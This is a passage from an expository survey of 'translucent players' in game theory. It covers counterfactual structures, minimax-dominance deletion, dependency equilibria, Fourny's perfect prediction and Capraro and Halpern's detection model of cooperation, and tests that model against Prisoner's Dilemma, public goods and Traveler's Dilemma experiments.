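Halpern and Pass decided against writing the leaks into the rules of the game because there is no limit to the number of leaks and responses. One firm's plan might leak, the other firm might revise its own plan, the revision might leak, and so on, so a strategy would have to be infinitely long. It is also unclear what "planning to sue" means for a firm that may change its plan after a leak, or after guessing that its rival has changed course.

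Nigel Howard had tried another direct approach in the 1960s with his theory of *metagames*, in which players choose rules for responding to each other. Firm 2 has two moves but four rules for responding to firm 1's move: always cooperate, always sue, copy it, or do the opposite. Firm 1 can respond to firm 2's rule in 16 ways, since it picks one of two moves for each of the four rules. Firm 2 can respond to those in 65,536 ways, and the hierarchy never ends. Halpern and Pass remark that such hierarchies have not proved useful in applications. In their own model, a player has beliefs about how the others would respond to her but doesn't specify how she would respond to them.

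### States, beliefs and switches

They represent these beliefs with a *counterfactual structure*, which has four parts:

- A finite set of states.
- A strategy for every player in every state. A state here includes what the players themselves do.
- Beliefs, which are each player's probabilities for the states. They can differ from one state to another, but a player is always certain of her own strategy and her own beliefs.
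- A closest-state function *f*. If player *i* switched to strategy σ′ in state ω, the result would be the state *f*(ω, *i*, σ′). She plays σ′ in that state. If she already plays σ′ in ω, the result is ω itself.

A switch may set off a chain of reactions, and *f* gives the state in which the chain ends. Because *f* gives one definite state rather than a lottery over states, a leak with probability 0.1 is modeled as uncertainty about which state holds. Suppose firm 1 thinks that one of two states holds. The firms cooperate in both, but firm 2 would find out about a plan to sue in only one of them, the "leaky" state.

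| State | Firm 1's probability | Result if firm 1 switched to suing | Firm 1's payoff after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.1 | Both firms sue | −19 |
| Tight | 0.9 | Only firm 1 sues | 1 |

Moving each state's probability to the state that *f* assigns to it gives firm 1's *counterfactual belief* about suing. Firm 1 therefore believes that if it sued, there would be a 10% chance that both firms sue and a 90% chance that it sues alone. Its expected payoff from suing is 0.1 × (−19) + 0.9 × 1 = −1, as before.

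A player with strategy σ is rational if, for every alternative σ′,

Σ P(ω) · u(σ, others' strategies in ω) ≥ Σ P(ω) · u(σ′, others' strategies in *f*(ω, *i*, σ′)),

where both sums are over all states ω. The only difference from the opaque player's condition is that the right-hand side uses what the others would do after the switch. For firm 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is −1, so cooperating is rational. If *f* always left firm 2's strategy alone, the right side would be 1 and cooperating would be irrational. Suing still earns 1 more than cooperating against any fixed move by firm 2, but firm 1 doesn't think that firm 2's move is fixed.

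The player evaluates a switch in strategy using her current beliefs. Halpern and Pass give the example of a cautious player considering a reckless strategy. Their model allows that she might judge its prospects differently if she were actually in a reckless mood. Their theorems hold whether or not players are also required to know their own counterfactual beliefs.

### Believing that others would still be rational

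Game theorists usually assume *common belief in rationality*, which means that every player is rational, believes that every player is rational, believes that every player believes this, and so on. A strategy is *rationalizable* if an opaque player could choose it under this assumption. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suing is the only rationalizable strategy.

For translucent players, this assumption leaves a gap. Firm 1 could believe that firm 2 is rational as things stand but would do something senseless if firm 1 changed its plan. Halpern and Pass therefore say that a player *counterfactually believes* something if she is certain that it is true and would still be true if she switched to any other strategy. *Common counterfactual belief of rationality* then means that

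1. everyone is rational,
2. everyone counterfactually believes that everyone else is rational,
3. everyone counterfactually believes that everyone else meets conditions 1 and 2, and so on without end.

The word "else" means that a player doesn't have to believe she would be rational herself after switching. Firm 1 cooperates because it thinks suing would be a mistake, so it can hardly believe that it would be rational if it sued. A player could believe she would be rational after any switch only if every strategy open to her were rational given her beliefs.

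Firm 1 has to believe that firm 2 would be rational. If firm 1's plan to sue stayed secret, firm 2 would go on cooperating for the same reasons as before. If the plan leaked, firm 2 would sue, and it would have to believe that suing was its best option. If firm 1 sues regardless, suing back gives firm 2 −19, while returning to cooperation gives it −20.

But firm 2 is translucent too. Suppose it thinks that firm 1 would notice its return to cooperation with probability *d* and then also cooperate. Returning to cooperation is then worth −20(1 − *d*), which is more than −19 if *d* is above 0.05. If peaceful intentions leaked as often as hostile ones and firm 1 always matched them, firm 2 would not sue back, and firm 1 would have nothing to fear. With these payoffs, the argument for cooperation works only if a rival finds out about hostile plans more than 5% of the time and a firm expects its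 own return to cooperation to be matched at most 5% of the time. The model allows this difference, but the story about leaky boards doesn't explain it.

### Which strategies survive

Halpern and Pass prove two main results about common counterfactual belief of rationality. One assumes closest-state functions under which a player's switching strategies never changes the strategies or beliefs of the others. The strategies that players can then choose are exactly the rationalizable ones, so standard theory is a special case of the model. In this case, both firms sue.

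The other result allows any closest-state function. The strategies that players can choose are then exactly those that survive the repeated deletion of minimax dominated strategies. A strategy σ is *minimax dominated* if some other strategy σ′ satisfies

min u(σ′, τ′) > max u(σ, τ),

where τ and τ′ each range over everything the others might do. The worst result of σ′ is then better than the best result of σ, so no belief about the others' reactions could justify playing σ.

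If no strategy dominates σ in this way, the player can justify σ by believing that the others are doing whatever is best for her when she plays it, and that they would respond to any switch with whatever is worst for her. Firm 1 can earn as much as 0 by cooperating and as little as −19 by suing, so cooperating is not minimax dominated.

The deletion has to be repeated because the other players would respond to a player's switch only with strategies that are rational for them. Once a strategy has been deleted, players no longer treat it as possible, so the best and worst cases of the remaining strategies may change.

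In Halpern and Pass's example, two players each announce a whole number from 1 to *k*. Both earn the lower of the two numbers, and whoever announced the higher one earns an extra 0.5. The table gives the worst and best payoffs of each announcement for *k* = 4.

| Announcement | Opponent may say 1 to 4 | Opponent may say 2 to 4 | Opponent may say 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | deleted | deleted |
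| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 2 to 2 | deleted |
| 3 | 1.5 to 3 | 2.5 to 3 | 3 to 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 to 4 | 2.5 to 4 | 3.5 to 4 |

Announcing 1 earns exactly 1, and any other number earns at least 1.5, so 1 is deleted first. With 1 gone, announcing 2 earns exactly 2 and any higher number earns at least 2.5, so 2 is deleted next. Then 3 is deleted, and both players announce 4. With *k* numbers, the process takes *k* − 1 rounds. The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. Deleting some of the opponent's strategies can only lower a strategy's best case and raise another's worst case, so a strategy that could have been deleted earlier can still be deleted later.

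Opaque players would also announce 4. The two kinds of player differ in a game from Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017).

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 5 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **B** | 3, 2 | 6, 6 | 9, 7 |
| **C** | 5, 4 | 7, 8 | 8, 9 |

The row player earns at most 4 from A and at least 5 from C, so A is deleted. The column player then earns at most 4 from D and at least 6 from E, so D is deleted too. For opaque players, the deletion continues because F now earns the column player more than E in both remaining rows. She therefore plays F, and the row player's best reply is B, which gives payoffs of 9 and 7.

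For translucent players, the process stops with B, C, E and F remaining. They might, for example, settle on C and E, which gives the column player 8. If she switched to F and the row player stayed with C, she would get 9. But she may believe that he would respond with B, his best reply to F, which would give her only 7.

### When players know each other's strategies

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' beliefs about each other's strategies are also correct. Halpern and Pass add this condition to their model and find that the possible outcomes depend on which kind of belief in rationality the players share.

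With plain common belief in rationality, the possible outcomes are exactly the individually rational ones. With common counterfactual belief, an outcome must be individually rational in the smaller game left after the deletions. In the number game with *k* = 4, a player can guarantee herself 1.5 by announcing anything but 1. If both announce 2, each gets 2, so the outcome is individually rational. Each player can believe that if she switched to 3, the other would switch to 1, which would leave her with 1.5.

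Plain common belief allows this, because it requires the other player to be rational only as long as nobody switches. But announcing 1 is an empty threat, since it would earn him 1 when any other number would earn him at least 1.5. Common counterfactual belief excludes it, because players can then punish each other only with strategies that are rational for the punisher. The only outcome left is for both to announce 4. Players whose programs read each other's code can sustain a larger set of outcomes, because a program carries out a punishment even if that hurts its owner.

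The deletions don't make the requirement of individual rationality redundant. Suppose one option gives the row player 100 for certain, and another gives either 150 or 50, depending on the column player's choice. The column player gets 0 whatever happens. The risky option survives deletion because it might give 150, but a player who knew it would give 50 would take the 100.

In the firms' game no strategy is minimax dominated, so both versions allow the same outcomes. Suing guarantees a firm at least −19, which rules out only the outcomes where one firm sues alone and the other gets −20. The firms can still both cooperate or both sue.

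### Limits of the characterisation

The model therefore explains how cooperation can be rational but doesn't predict it. Fourny points out that in many games most strategies survive the deletions. This happens because the model allows players to believe almost anything about how others would react.

The theorem also covers only domination by pure strategies, which don't involve chance. Suppose a player can take a sure 4 or choose between two gambles. One pays 10 if her opponent goes left and 0 if he goes right, and the other pays the reverse. Neither gamble minimax dominates the sure 4, because each may pay 0. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, and he can't see the coin, she gets 5 on average whatever he does. The sure 4 survives in the model because she may believe that he would find out which gamble she had chosen.

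The general theorem allows a player to believe that switching strategies would completely change the others' behaviour, which is more than a small chance of detection can justify. Halpern and Pass suggest a restricted version in which, when a player imagines switching, the probability they assign to any event concerning the others' strategies and beliefs may change by at most ε. With ε = 0, only rationalizable strategies remain, and with ε = 1, the restriction has no effect. They left intermediate values for future work.

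If one of the two firms switches to suing, it gains 1, and its probability of being sued rises by at most ε, which lowers its expected payoff by at most 20ε. Cooperating can therefore be rational only if ε is at least 0.05. Other games are harder to analyze because the best and worst cases no longer determine which strategies a player can justify. In *Translucent Players* (2014), Valerio Capraro and Halpern use counterfactual structures to define a *translucent equilibrium*, which also covers mixed strategies, and use it to explain why people cooperate in experiments.

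### What makes the other player change?

The most serious objection to the model is that it doesn't require the dependence between players to be causal. When a plan leaks, firm 1's decision causes firm 2's. But the definition of the closest-state function doesn't mention causes, so the theorems also apply to two firms that file in sealed envelopes at the same moment, each believing that if it had filed differently, the other would have matched it. One may doubt that such a belief is ever reasonable.

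Two managers with the same training may well tend to make the same decision, even without a leak. Suppose firm 1 thinks there is a 45% chance that firm 2 sues if firm 1 cooperates, and a 55% chance if firm 1 sues. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates each act by the probabilities conditional on that act. Cooperating is then worth −20 × 0.45 = −9 and suing 1 − 20 × 0.55 = −10, so under this theory firm 1 should cooperate. *Causal decision theory* considers only the act's effects. Firm 1's envelope has no effect on firm 2's, so suing is better by 1 whatever firm 2 has decided.

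The standard test case for the two theories is *Newcomb's problem*. You can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who has always been right has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do so get $1,000,000 and those who take both get $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

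Halpern and Pass's model matches neither evidential nor causal decision theory exactly. A firm that is certain it will cooperate has no probabilities conditional on suing, so its beliefs about what would happen if it sued can't be conditional probabilities. Causal decision theorists also ask what would happen if the firm sued, but they usually assume that whatever an act can't cause would have stayed the same. The model doesn't require this, so anyone who applies it to players in sealed rooms has to give a reason why the other player would have acted differently.

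### Dependence through the order of moves

The economist Bruno Salcedo independently developed a similar theory, *conjectural rationalizability*. According to Halpern and Pass, it gives each player a separate belief about the others for each of her own actions, and Salcedo also characterises the strategies it allows as those that survive repeated deletion of minimax dominated strategies.

Salcedo (2013), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, also describes how such beliefs could be correct in a game played only once. His example, adapted from earlier work by Nishihara, is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two suspects who can confess or stay silent. They hire a lawyer to arrange their separate meetings with the prosecutor. The lawyer tells each suspect to stay silent, unless the other has already confessed. In that case, the lawyer tells the suspect to confess too.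 The lawyer reveals nothing else, so a suspect who hears "stay silent" doesn't know whether he is the first to decide.

The same arrangement works for the two firms. Suppose a firm thinks it is the first to decide with probability θ. If it is first and sues, it gets −19, because the other firm finds out and sues too. If it is second and sues, it gets 1, because the other firm has already cooperated. Suing therefore yields −19θ + (1 − θ) = 1 − 20θ on average, which is no better than cooperating if θ is at least 0.05. The lowest leak probability that can support cooperation is also 0.05, since a reaction to the lawsuit has the same effect in both cases.

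But the two firms' chances of going first must add up to 1. When *p* = 20, going first half the time is more than enough for each firm. When *p* = 1.5, cooperation is impossible because each firm would have to go first at least two thirds of the time. In general, the lawyer's method supports cooperation only if *p* is at least 2*r*. Salcedo proved that no other arrangement can do better if each player acts once and there are no binding commitments or side payments.

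Halpern and Pass's model still allows cooperation when *p* is 1.5, because each firm may believe that a plan to sue would leak with probability 0.7. If the firms can't revise their decisions and only the order of moves connects them, these beliefs can't both be correct. A causal reading thus makes the beliefs easy to justify but lets them support fewer outcomes. Salcedo's outcomes are only some of the individually rational ones.

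### Dependence through a common cause

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn looked for a way to make cooperation rational even when no information leaks between the players and neither moves first. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) recalls that he had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense.

A *dependency equilibrium* is a set of joint probabilities for the players' moves. Each move that a player makes with positive probability must have the highest expected utility conditional on her making it. The following joint probabilities are an example for the two firms.

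| | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 sues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 cooperates** | 0.648 | 0.152 |
| **Firm 1 sues** | 0.152 | 0.048 |

If firm 1 cooperates, firm 2 also cooperates with probability 0.648/0.8 = 0.81, and firm 1's expected payoff is −20 × 0.19 = −3.8. If firm 1 sues, firm 2 cooperates with probability 0.152/0.2 = 0.76, and firm 1's expected payoff is 1 − 20 × 0.24 = −3.8. Neither move is better, so this is an equilibrium. The firms here cooperate 80% of the time, but a similar equilibrium exists for every probability of cooperation *x*. Each firm's expected payoff is then −19(1 − *x*). At *x* = 1, both firms always cooperate and get 0.

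In that last equilibrium nobody sues, so probabilities conditional on suing are undefined. Spohn defines them as limits, using joint probabilities that give every pair of moves a positive probability. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that under his definition every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two moves each is a dependency equilibrium, but that this can fail under a slightly stricter definition. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, give a sufficient condition for the result to hold in larger games.

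Dependence doesn't always help the players. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In one of Spohn's dependency equilibria for this game, the sides always match. The losing player thinks that whichever side she shows, her opponent will have shown the same one, so she sees no reason to change. An opaque player could win half the time by choosing at random.

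Spohn admits that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", because each firm's move would have to influence the other's. He replies that two events can be correlated because they share a cause. On his account, a firm's decision situation (its beliefs, desires and intentions) causes its action, and the same cause may have shaped both firms' decision situations. In *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, he still assumes that the players' actions are causally independent but no longer assumes that their decisions are. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) uses models that explicitly represent the decision situation to argue that even a causal decision theorist should take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

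*Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* acknowledges the difficulty that models of games usually treat a player's move as an *intervention*, something the player sets from outside the causal system. An intervention on firm 1's move cuts that move's link to the common cause and leaves firm 2's move unchanged, so firm 1 gains 1 by suing. Spohn allows that players are free to break their entanglement, and that they defect if they do. But a firm that can break it alone, while the other goes on cooperating, has a reason to do so. To cooperate on these grounds, a firm has to regard its own decision as part of a shared state that it can't change by itself. Spohn's 2007 paper only outlines why a firm should see its decision this way.

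### Dependence through prediction

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny holds that one player's move can depend on the other's even if neither move causes the other, and that this dependence is more than a correlation. He follows the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who distinguishes causal from counterfactual independence. On this view, the predictor in Newcomb's problem would still have been right if you had chosen differently, so you should take one box.

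Fourny applies the idea to games by assuming that the players would be rational and would predict each other correctly whatever they did. He then eliminates outcomes instead of strategies. In the firms' game, the reasoning has two steps.

1. Suing guarantees a firm at least −19. A firm that foresaw that it would cooperate, be sued and get −20 would therefore have sued instead. This rules out both outcomes in which only one firm sues.
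2. The only outcomes left are mutual cooperation and mutual suing. A firm that cooperated would now be sure of 0, so it would not accept −19. This rules out mutual suing.

Cooperation is therefore the only possible outcome, whereas Halpern and Pass's model also allows both firms to sue. Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in 1983 using an idea he called *superrationality*. He argued that two players who face the same problem and reason perfectly will reach the same answer, so they should choose the answer that is best when both give it. His argument applies only when the players' positions are symmetric, while Fourny's method applies to any finite game in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

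The extra strength comes from very strong assumptions. Halpern and Pass require only that everyone else would be rational if one player switched, but Fourny also requires this of the player who switches. Once the reasoning is complete, every alternative to the solution is contradictory, so Fourny has to use impossible states, much as one does to model an agent that is unsure about mathematics.

Fourny argues that the players don't have to predict each other perfectly as long as they believe that they do. This belief is enough to explain why a person who thinks others can predict her would be honest, but it doesn't protect her. If only one firm holds the belief, the other can sue it and gain 1 while the firm that holds the belief loses 20.

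Fourny proved that a game has at most one such solution, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But some games have no solution, such as one in which Clara and David want to meet but each would rather meet in their own part of town.

| | David goes to Clara's area | David stays in his own |
|---|---|---|
| **Clara stays in her own area** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
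| **Clara goes to David's area** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Each can guarantee a payoff of 2 by staying put, so the first outcome to be eliminated is the one in which both travel. With that outcome gone, each is sure of 3 by travelling, so they won't both stay put. Two outcomes are left, and Clara and David meet in both. But Clara is now sure of 4 if she stays in her own area, so she won't accept 3 and rules out David's favourite outcome. David rules out hers by the same reasoning, and no outcome is left. Of the 12 million games with three moves per player that Fourny examined, about 9 million had a solution and the rest had none. In Halpern and Pass's model, all four strategies in the meeting game survive.

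## Cooperation when a change of plan may be detected

Halpern and Pass let players hold so many different beliefs about each other's reactions that experiments can hardly test their theory. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern reduce these beliefs to two numbers and work out when such beliefs make cooperation rational.

One application of translucency is to *social dilemmas*, defined here as games with exactly one Nash equilibrium and exactly one outcome with the highest total payoff, which every player prefers to the equilibrium. A player cooperates by playing their part in the best outcome and defects by playing their part in the equilibrium. Experimenters often have strangers play such games once, anonymously, over computers. Many people cooperate even though nobody can retaliate later.

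The model describes a player who intends to cooperate and believes three things:

- If she deviates, each other player will notice with probability *a*, independently of the rest.
- Anyone who notices will defect.
- Anyone who doesn't notice will cooperate with probability *q* and otherwise defect.

Deviating therefore lowers the probability that any given player cooperates from *q* to (1 − *a*)*q*. If *a* is 0, she is an ordinary opaque player.

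### Conditions for four games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*, and a defector pays and gives nothing. Cooperating earns *qb* − *c* on average, and defecting earns (1 − *a*)*qb*. Cooperating is better if

*aqb* > *c*.

With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.6, *a* must be above 0.42. This threshold falls to 0.17 if the benefit *b* is 10 and rises to 0.83 if it is 2. The condition for the two firms with leaky boards, *qep* > *r*, has the same form, with *p* as the benefit and *r* as the cost.

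In the *public goods game*, *N* players each have $1 and decide how much of it to put into a shared pot. Every player then receives ρ for each dollar in the pot, whether she contributed or not. Since ρ is below 1 and ρ*N* is above 1, a contribution costs the contributor money but benefits the group. A player who contributes her dollar expects ρ(1 + *q*(*N* − 1)). If she keeps it, she expects 1 + ρ(1 − *a*)*q*(*N* − 1). Contributing is better if

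*aq*ρ(*N* − 1) > 1 − ρ.

The left side is what she would lose because some of the others noticed and kept their own dollars, and the right side is the net cost of contributing. With ρ = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6, *a* has to be above 0.83 in a group of 4, but only above 0.28 in a group of 10 and 0.06 in a group of 40.

In the *Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim an amount between *L* and *H*. If the claims are equal, both owners get that amount. If they differ, both get the lower claim, plus a bonus *B* for whoever made it and minus a penalty *B* for the other. Opaque players undercut each other until both claim *L*. A translucent player who claims *H* expects *qH* + (1 − *q*)(*L* − *B*), and her best deviation is either to *L* or to *H* − 1. Claiming *H* is at least as good as claiming *L* if

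*B* ≤ *q*(*H* − *L*)/(1 − *aq*).

It is at least as good as claiming *H* − 1 if *a* is ½ or more, or if

*B* ≤ (1 + *a*(*H* − *L* − 1))/(1 − 2*a*).

*Translucent Players* prints the second numerator as *H* − *L* − 1, but the inequality in its proof gives the numerator used here. Suppose claims can range from $2 to $100 and *q* is 0.6. An opaque player will claim $100 only if the bonus is at most $1. A translucent player will do so for bonuses up to $13 if *a* = 0.1, and up to about $72 if *a* = 0.3. A small chance of detection has a large effect because a traveller who undercuts to gain a few dollars could lose almost her whole claim.

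In *Bertrand competition*, *N* firms each name a price between a floor *L* and a ceiling *H*. The cheapest firm makes the sale and earns its price, and firms that tie for cheapest share the sale equally. Write γ for (1 − *a*)*q*. The expected payoffs are then

- *q*ᴺ⁻¹*H*/*N* for charging *H*, because the firm sells only if all its rivals charge *H* too,
- γᴺ⁻¹(*H* − 1) for charging *H* − 1,
- *L*(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹)/*N* for charging *L*.

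Cooperating is rational if the first of these is at least as large as the other two.

### Comparison with experiments

People differ in their beliefs, so cooperation should become more common when a game's condition for it becomes easier to meet. Capraro and Halpern list six regularities from earlier experiments and say the model accounts for all of them.

| Game | Change | Effect on cooperation in experiments |
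|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Higher benefit or lower cost | More |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Higher bonus and penalty | Less |
| Public goods | Higher return ρ | More |
| Public goods | More players | More |
| Bertrand competition | More firms | Less |
| Bertrand competition | Higher price floor | Less |

Five of the six follow directly from the conditions, but the effect of adding firms in Bertrand competition does not. Suppose a firm has *a* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6, and prices range from 2 to 100. With one rival, it expects 30 from charging 100 and 35.6 from charging 99, so it undercuts. With three rivals, more firms might notice the lower price. The firm then expects 5.4 from charging 100 and 4.6 from charging 99, so it cooperates. With seven or more rivals, it stops cooperating again because they are too unlikely to all charge 100. The model therefore predicts less cooperation in large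 markets, but its prediction for a change from two firms to four depends on how beliefs are spread across the population.

The evidence on public goods is also more mixed than the table suggests. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* notes that researchers have disagreed about the effect of group size for half a century. Artinger and Vulkan (2016), in *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?*, compared groups of 4 to 100 players and found no change in overall cooperation, although women cooperated more in larger groups.

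Some of the disagreement may come from what experimenters hold fixed. The model predicts more cooperation in larger groups if ρ stays the same, but when the group's total return ρ*N* is fixed instead, each player's own return shrinks as the group grows. With ρ*N* = 2 and *q* = 0.6, the lowest sufficient *a* rises from 0.56 in a group of 4 to 0.79 in a group of 20 and 0.81 in a group of 40. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* reports one-shot games with these three group sizes. When the total return was fixed, groups of 20 cooperated less, as the model predicts, but groups of 40 did not.

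In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) used a game in which the benefit of cooperation grows quickly at first and then levels off. Groups of intermediate size cooperated most. The model gives the same pattern if each player's return stays constant up to a certain group size and shrinks beyond it.

Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players is harder to explain with the model. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated less in this game, though they cooperated more in the public goods game. If each cooperator's benefit is split equally among the other players, the condition for cooperation is still *aqb* > *c* at any group size. If every other player gets the full benefit, the condition is easier to meet in larger groups. In both versions,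 the model can predict less cooperation in larger groups only if *a* or *q* is lower in those groups.

The model also cannot account for people who cooperate halfway. In the model, a player who deviates at all should give nothing, because a small deviation is as likely to be noticed as a large one. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Capraro, Jordan and Rand, 2014), players chose how much to give, and their choices clustered at nothing, half and everything at every ratio of benefit to cost. A higher ratio led fewer people to give nothing and more to give everything, but a substantial share gave half at every ratio.

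### Eight versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma

A later set of experiments shows more precisely which payoffs matter. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran three experiments with 1,993 participants in total. Write *R* for the payoff when both players cooperate and *P* for the payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. They varied three incentives:

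- *efficiency*, (*R* − *P*)/*R*, is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection,
- *temptation*, (*T* − *R*)/*T*, is the gain from defecting against a cooperator,
- *risk*, (*P* − *S*)/*P*, is the loss from cooperating with a defector.

In a preliminary experiment, 62 people played 15 games. For the two main experiments, the researchers designed eight games that combine a high or low value of each incentive, so they could change one incentive while keeping the other two constant. In the first, 162 students and 160 online workers played all eight games and learned no results until the end. In the second, 1,609 online workers each played a single game.

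For payoffs of this general form, Capraro and Halpern's assumptions make cooperation rational if

*aq*(*T* − *P*) > *q*(*T* − *R*) + (1 − *q*)(*P* − *S*).

The left side is the expected loss if the other player notices, and the right side is the gain from defecting unnoticed. The table gives the lowest *a* that satisfies this condition when *q* is 0.8, next to the percentage of people who cooperated. *R* is 500 in every game.

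| Game | *T* | *P* | *S* | Lowest *a* | Students | Online, eight games | Online, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.32 | 49 | 59 | 61 |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.36 | 45 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 36 | 47 | 59 |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.58 | 38 | 40 | 53 |
| 5 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.78 | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| 6 | 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.95 | 33 | 48 | 50 |
| 7 | 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.89 | 28 | 45 | 56 |
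| 8 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.98 | 28 | 42 | 53 |

Higher efficiency increased cooperation in all three experiments. Among people who played a single game, about 59% cooperated in the four high-efficiency games and 52% in the other four. Temptation reduced cooperation in the first main experiment but had no significant effect in the second. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice temptation more when they see it change from game to game. Risk had no significant effect in any experiment.

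The finding on risk differs from that of the economist Friederike Mengel, who concluded from an earlier meta-analysis of 73 games that risk explained cooperation best. When Gächter and colleagues kept only the 36 games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, the effect of risk was no longer significant, though 36 games may be too few to detect it.

The translucency model ranks the students' eight games almost correctly, but a simple index from the 1960s, (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*), ranks them about as well without any assumptions about detection. The model also predicts much larger differences between games than the experiments found. If everyone had *q* = 0.8 and *a* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, cooperation would fall from 68% in game 1 to about 2% in game 8. The observed rate fell from 61% to 53% among people who played one game. With *q* = 0.6, nobody should cooperate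 in games 5 to 8, even if certain that the other player would notice a deviation. In game 5, for instance, cooperating would earn such a player 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 180 = 372 on average, while mutual defection would earn 400.

### Rival explanations

The closest rival is a concern for other people's payoffs. In a model by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, players care about their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever is worst off. Consider a player who ignores the last of these and gives the total a weight *w* and her own payoff a weight 1 − *w*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers her own payoff by *c* and raises the total by *b* − *c*, so she cooperates if

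*wb* > *c*.

This is the translucency condition with *w* in place of *aq*, so experimenters can't distinguish the two explanations by changing *b* and *c*. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that Charness and Rabin's model also yields all six regularities, although Barcelo and Capraro report that a one-parameter version doesn't fit their results on group size.

Beliefs play different roles in the two explanations. A translucent player is more likely to cooperate if she thinks the other player will, whereas the condition for cooperating out of concern for the total, *wb* > *c*, doesn't depend on *q*. In Gächter and colleagues' experiments, people who expected cooperation cooperated more often. This favours translucency over a pure concern for the total, but people who simply like to return a favour would be expected to do the same.

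A sharper test is to tell people what the other player has done. A translucent player who knows the other's move has no reason to fear a reaction, and so should defect. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that 37% of people cooperated when they didn't know the other's move, but only 10% did when they knew it.

Theories on which people care only about payoffs, their own or other people's, have trouble explaining this result. On these theories, someone who cooperates without knowing the other player's move must prefer cooperating in at least one of the two possible cases, or she would have defected. So if 37% cooperate without knowing, at least 37% should cooperate in one case or the other. If both cases are equally common, the average cooperation rate among players who know the other's move should be at least 18.5%, well above 10%.

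Shafir and Tversky's own explanation was *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as though their choice could influence the other player's, though they know it can't. Capraro and Halpern suggest that their model can also formalise this idea. The test therefore supports a family of explanations, of which detection is only one.

Two other theories do worse. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the standard version, the probabilities follow the logit rule. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma always earns *c* more than cooperating, so a player cooperates with probability

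1/(1 + e^(λ*c*)),

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. This is always below ½, and the benefit *b* has no effect on it. In experiments, however, a higher benefit leads to more cooperation, and close to 80% of people cooperated when *b* was ten times *c*.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of *inequity aversion* assumes that people dislike having less than others and, to a lesser degree, having more. If everyone else contributes in the public goods game, a player who keeps her dollar gains 1 − ρ and ends up $1 ahead. She contributes if her dislike of being ahead is at least as great as that gain, regardless of the number of players. The model therefore gives no clear prediction about group size. It also mispredicts what people do when they choose between giving a dollar to an anonymous stranger and burning it. Giving puts the stranger ahead, so a person who mainly dislikes inequality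 should burn the dollar, but over 90% gave it away.

Capraro and Halpern also consider a player who worries that her social group might find out what she did. This extension covers choices that no other player can react to, and the 2019 version of *Translucent Players* adds God as a possible observer. In one experiment, each person could either take a sum from a stranger or give the stranger the same sum. The total is the same either way and somebody ends up behind, so Charness and Rabin's model never favours giving. About one person in six preferred to give (a quarter in the 2014 version). The extension can explain this if people expect their group to approve, but it does so by adding approval to the payoffs. It therefore loses the original model's advantage, which was that it could explain cooperation among people who care only about their own money.

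### Why an anonymous player would expect detection

Subjects who sit at separate computers and never meet can't notice or respond to each other's changes of plan. Capraro and Halpern accept this. The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues argue that people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory, and Capraro and Halpern build on this work by suggesting that people bring beliefs too. In everyday life, a guilty look can give a person away at once, and others may learn what she did and treat her differently later. Capraro and Halpern think subjects still expect this in the laboratory, though they call the belief "arguably inappropriate" there.

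Research on the *illusion of transparency* makes it plausible that people overestimate *a* when others can observe them. Thomas Gilovich and colleagues found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that people think their disgust is more visible than it is. These findings don't show that people also overestimate *a* when nobody can observe them.

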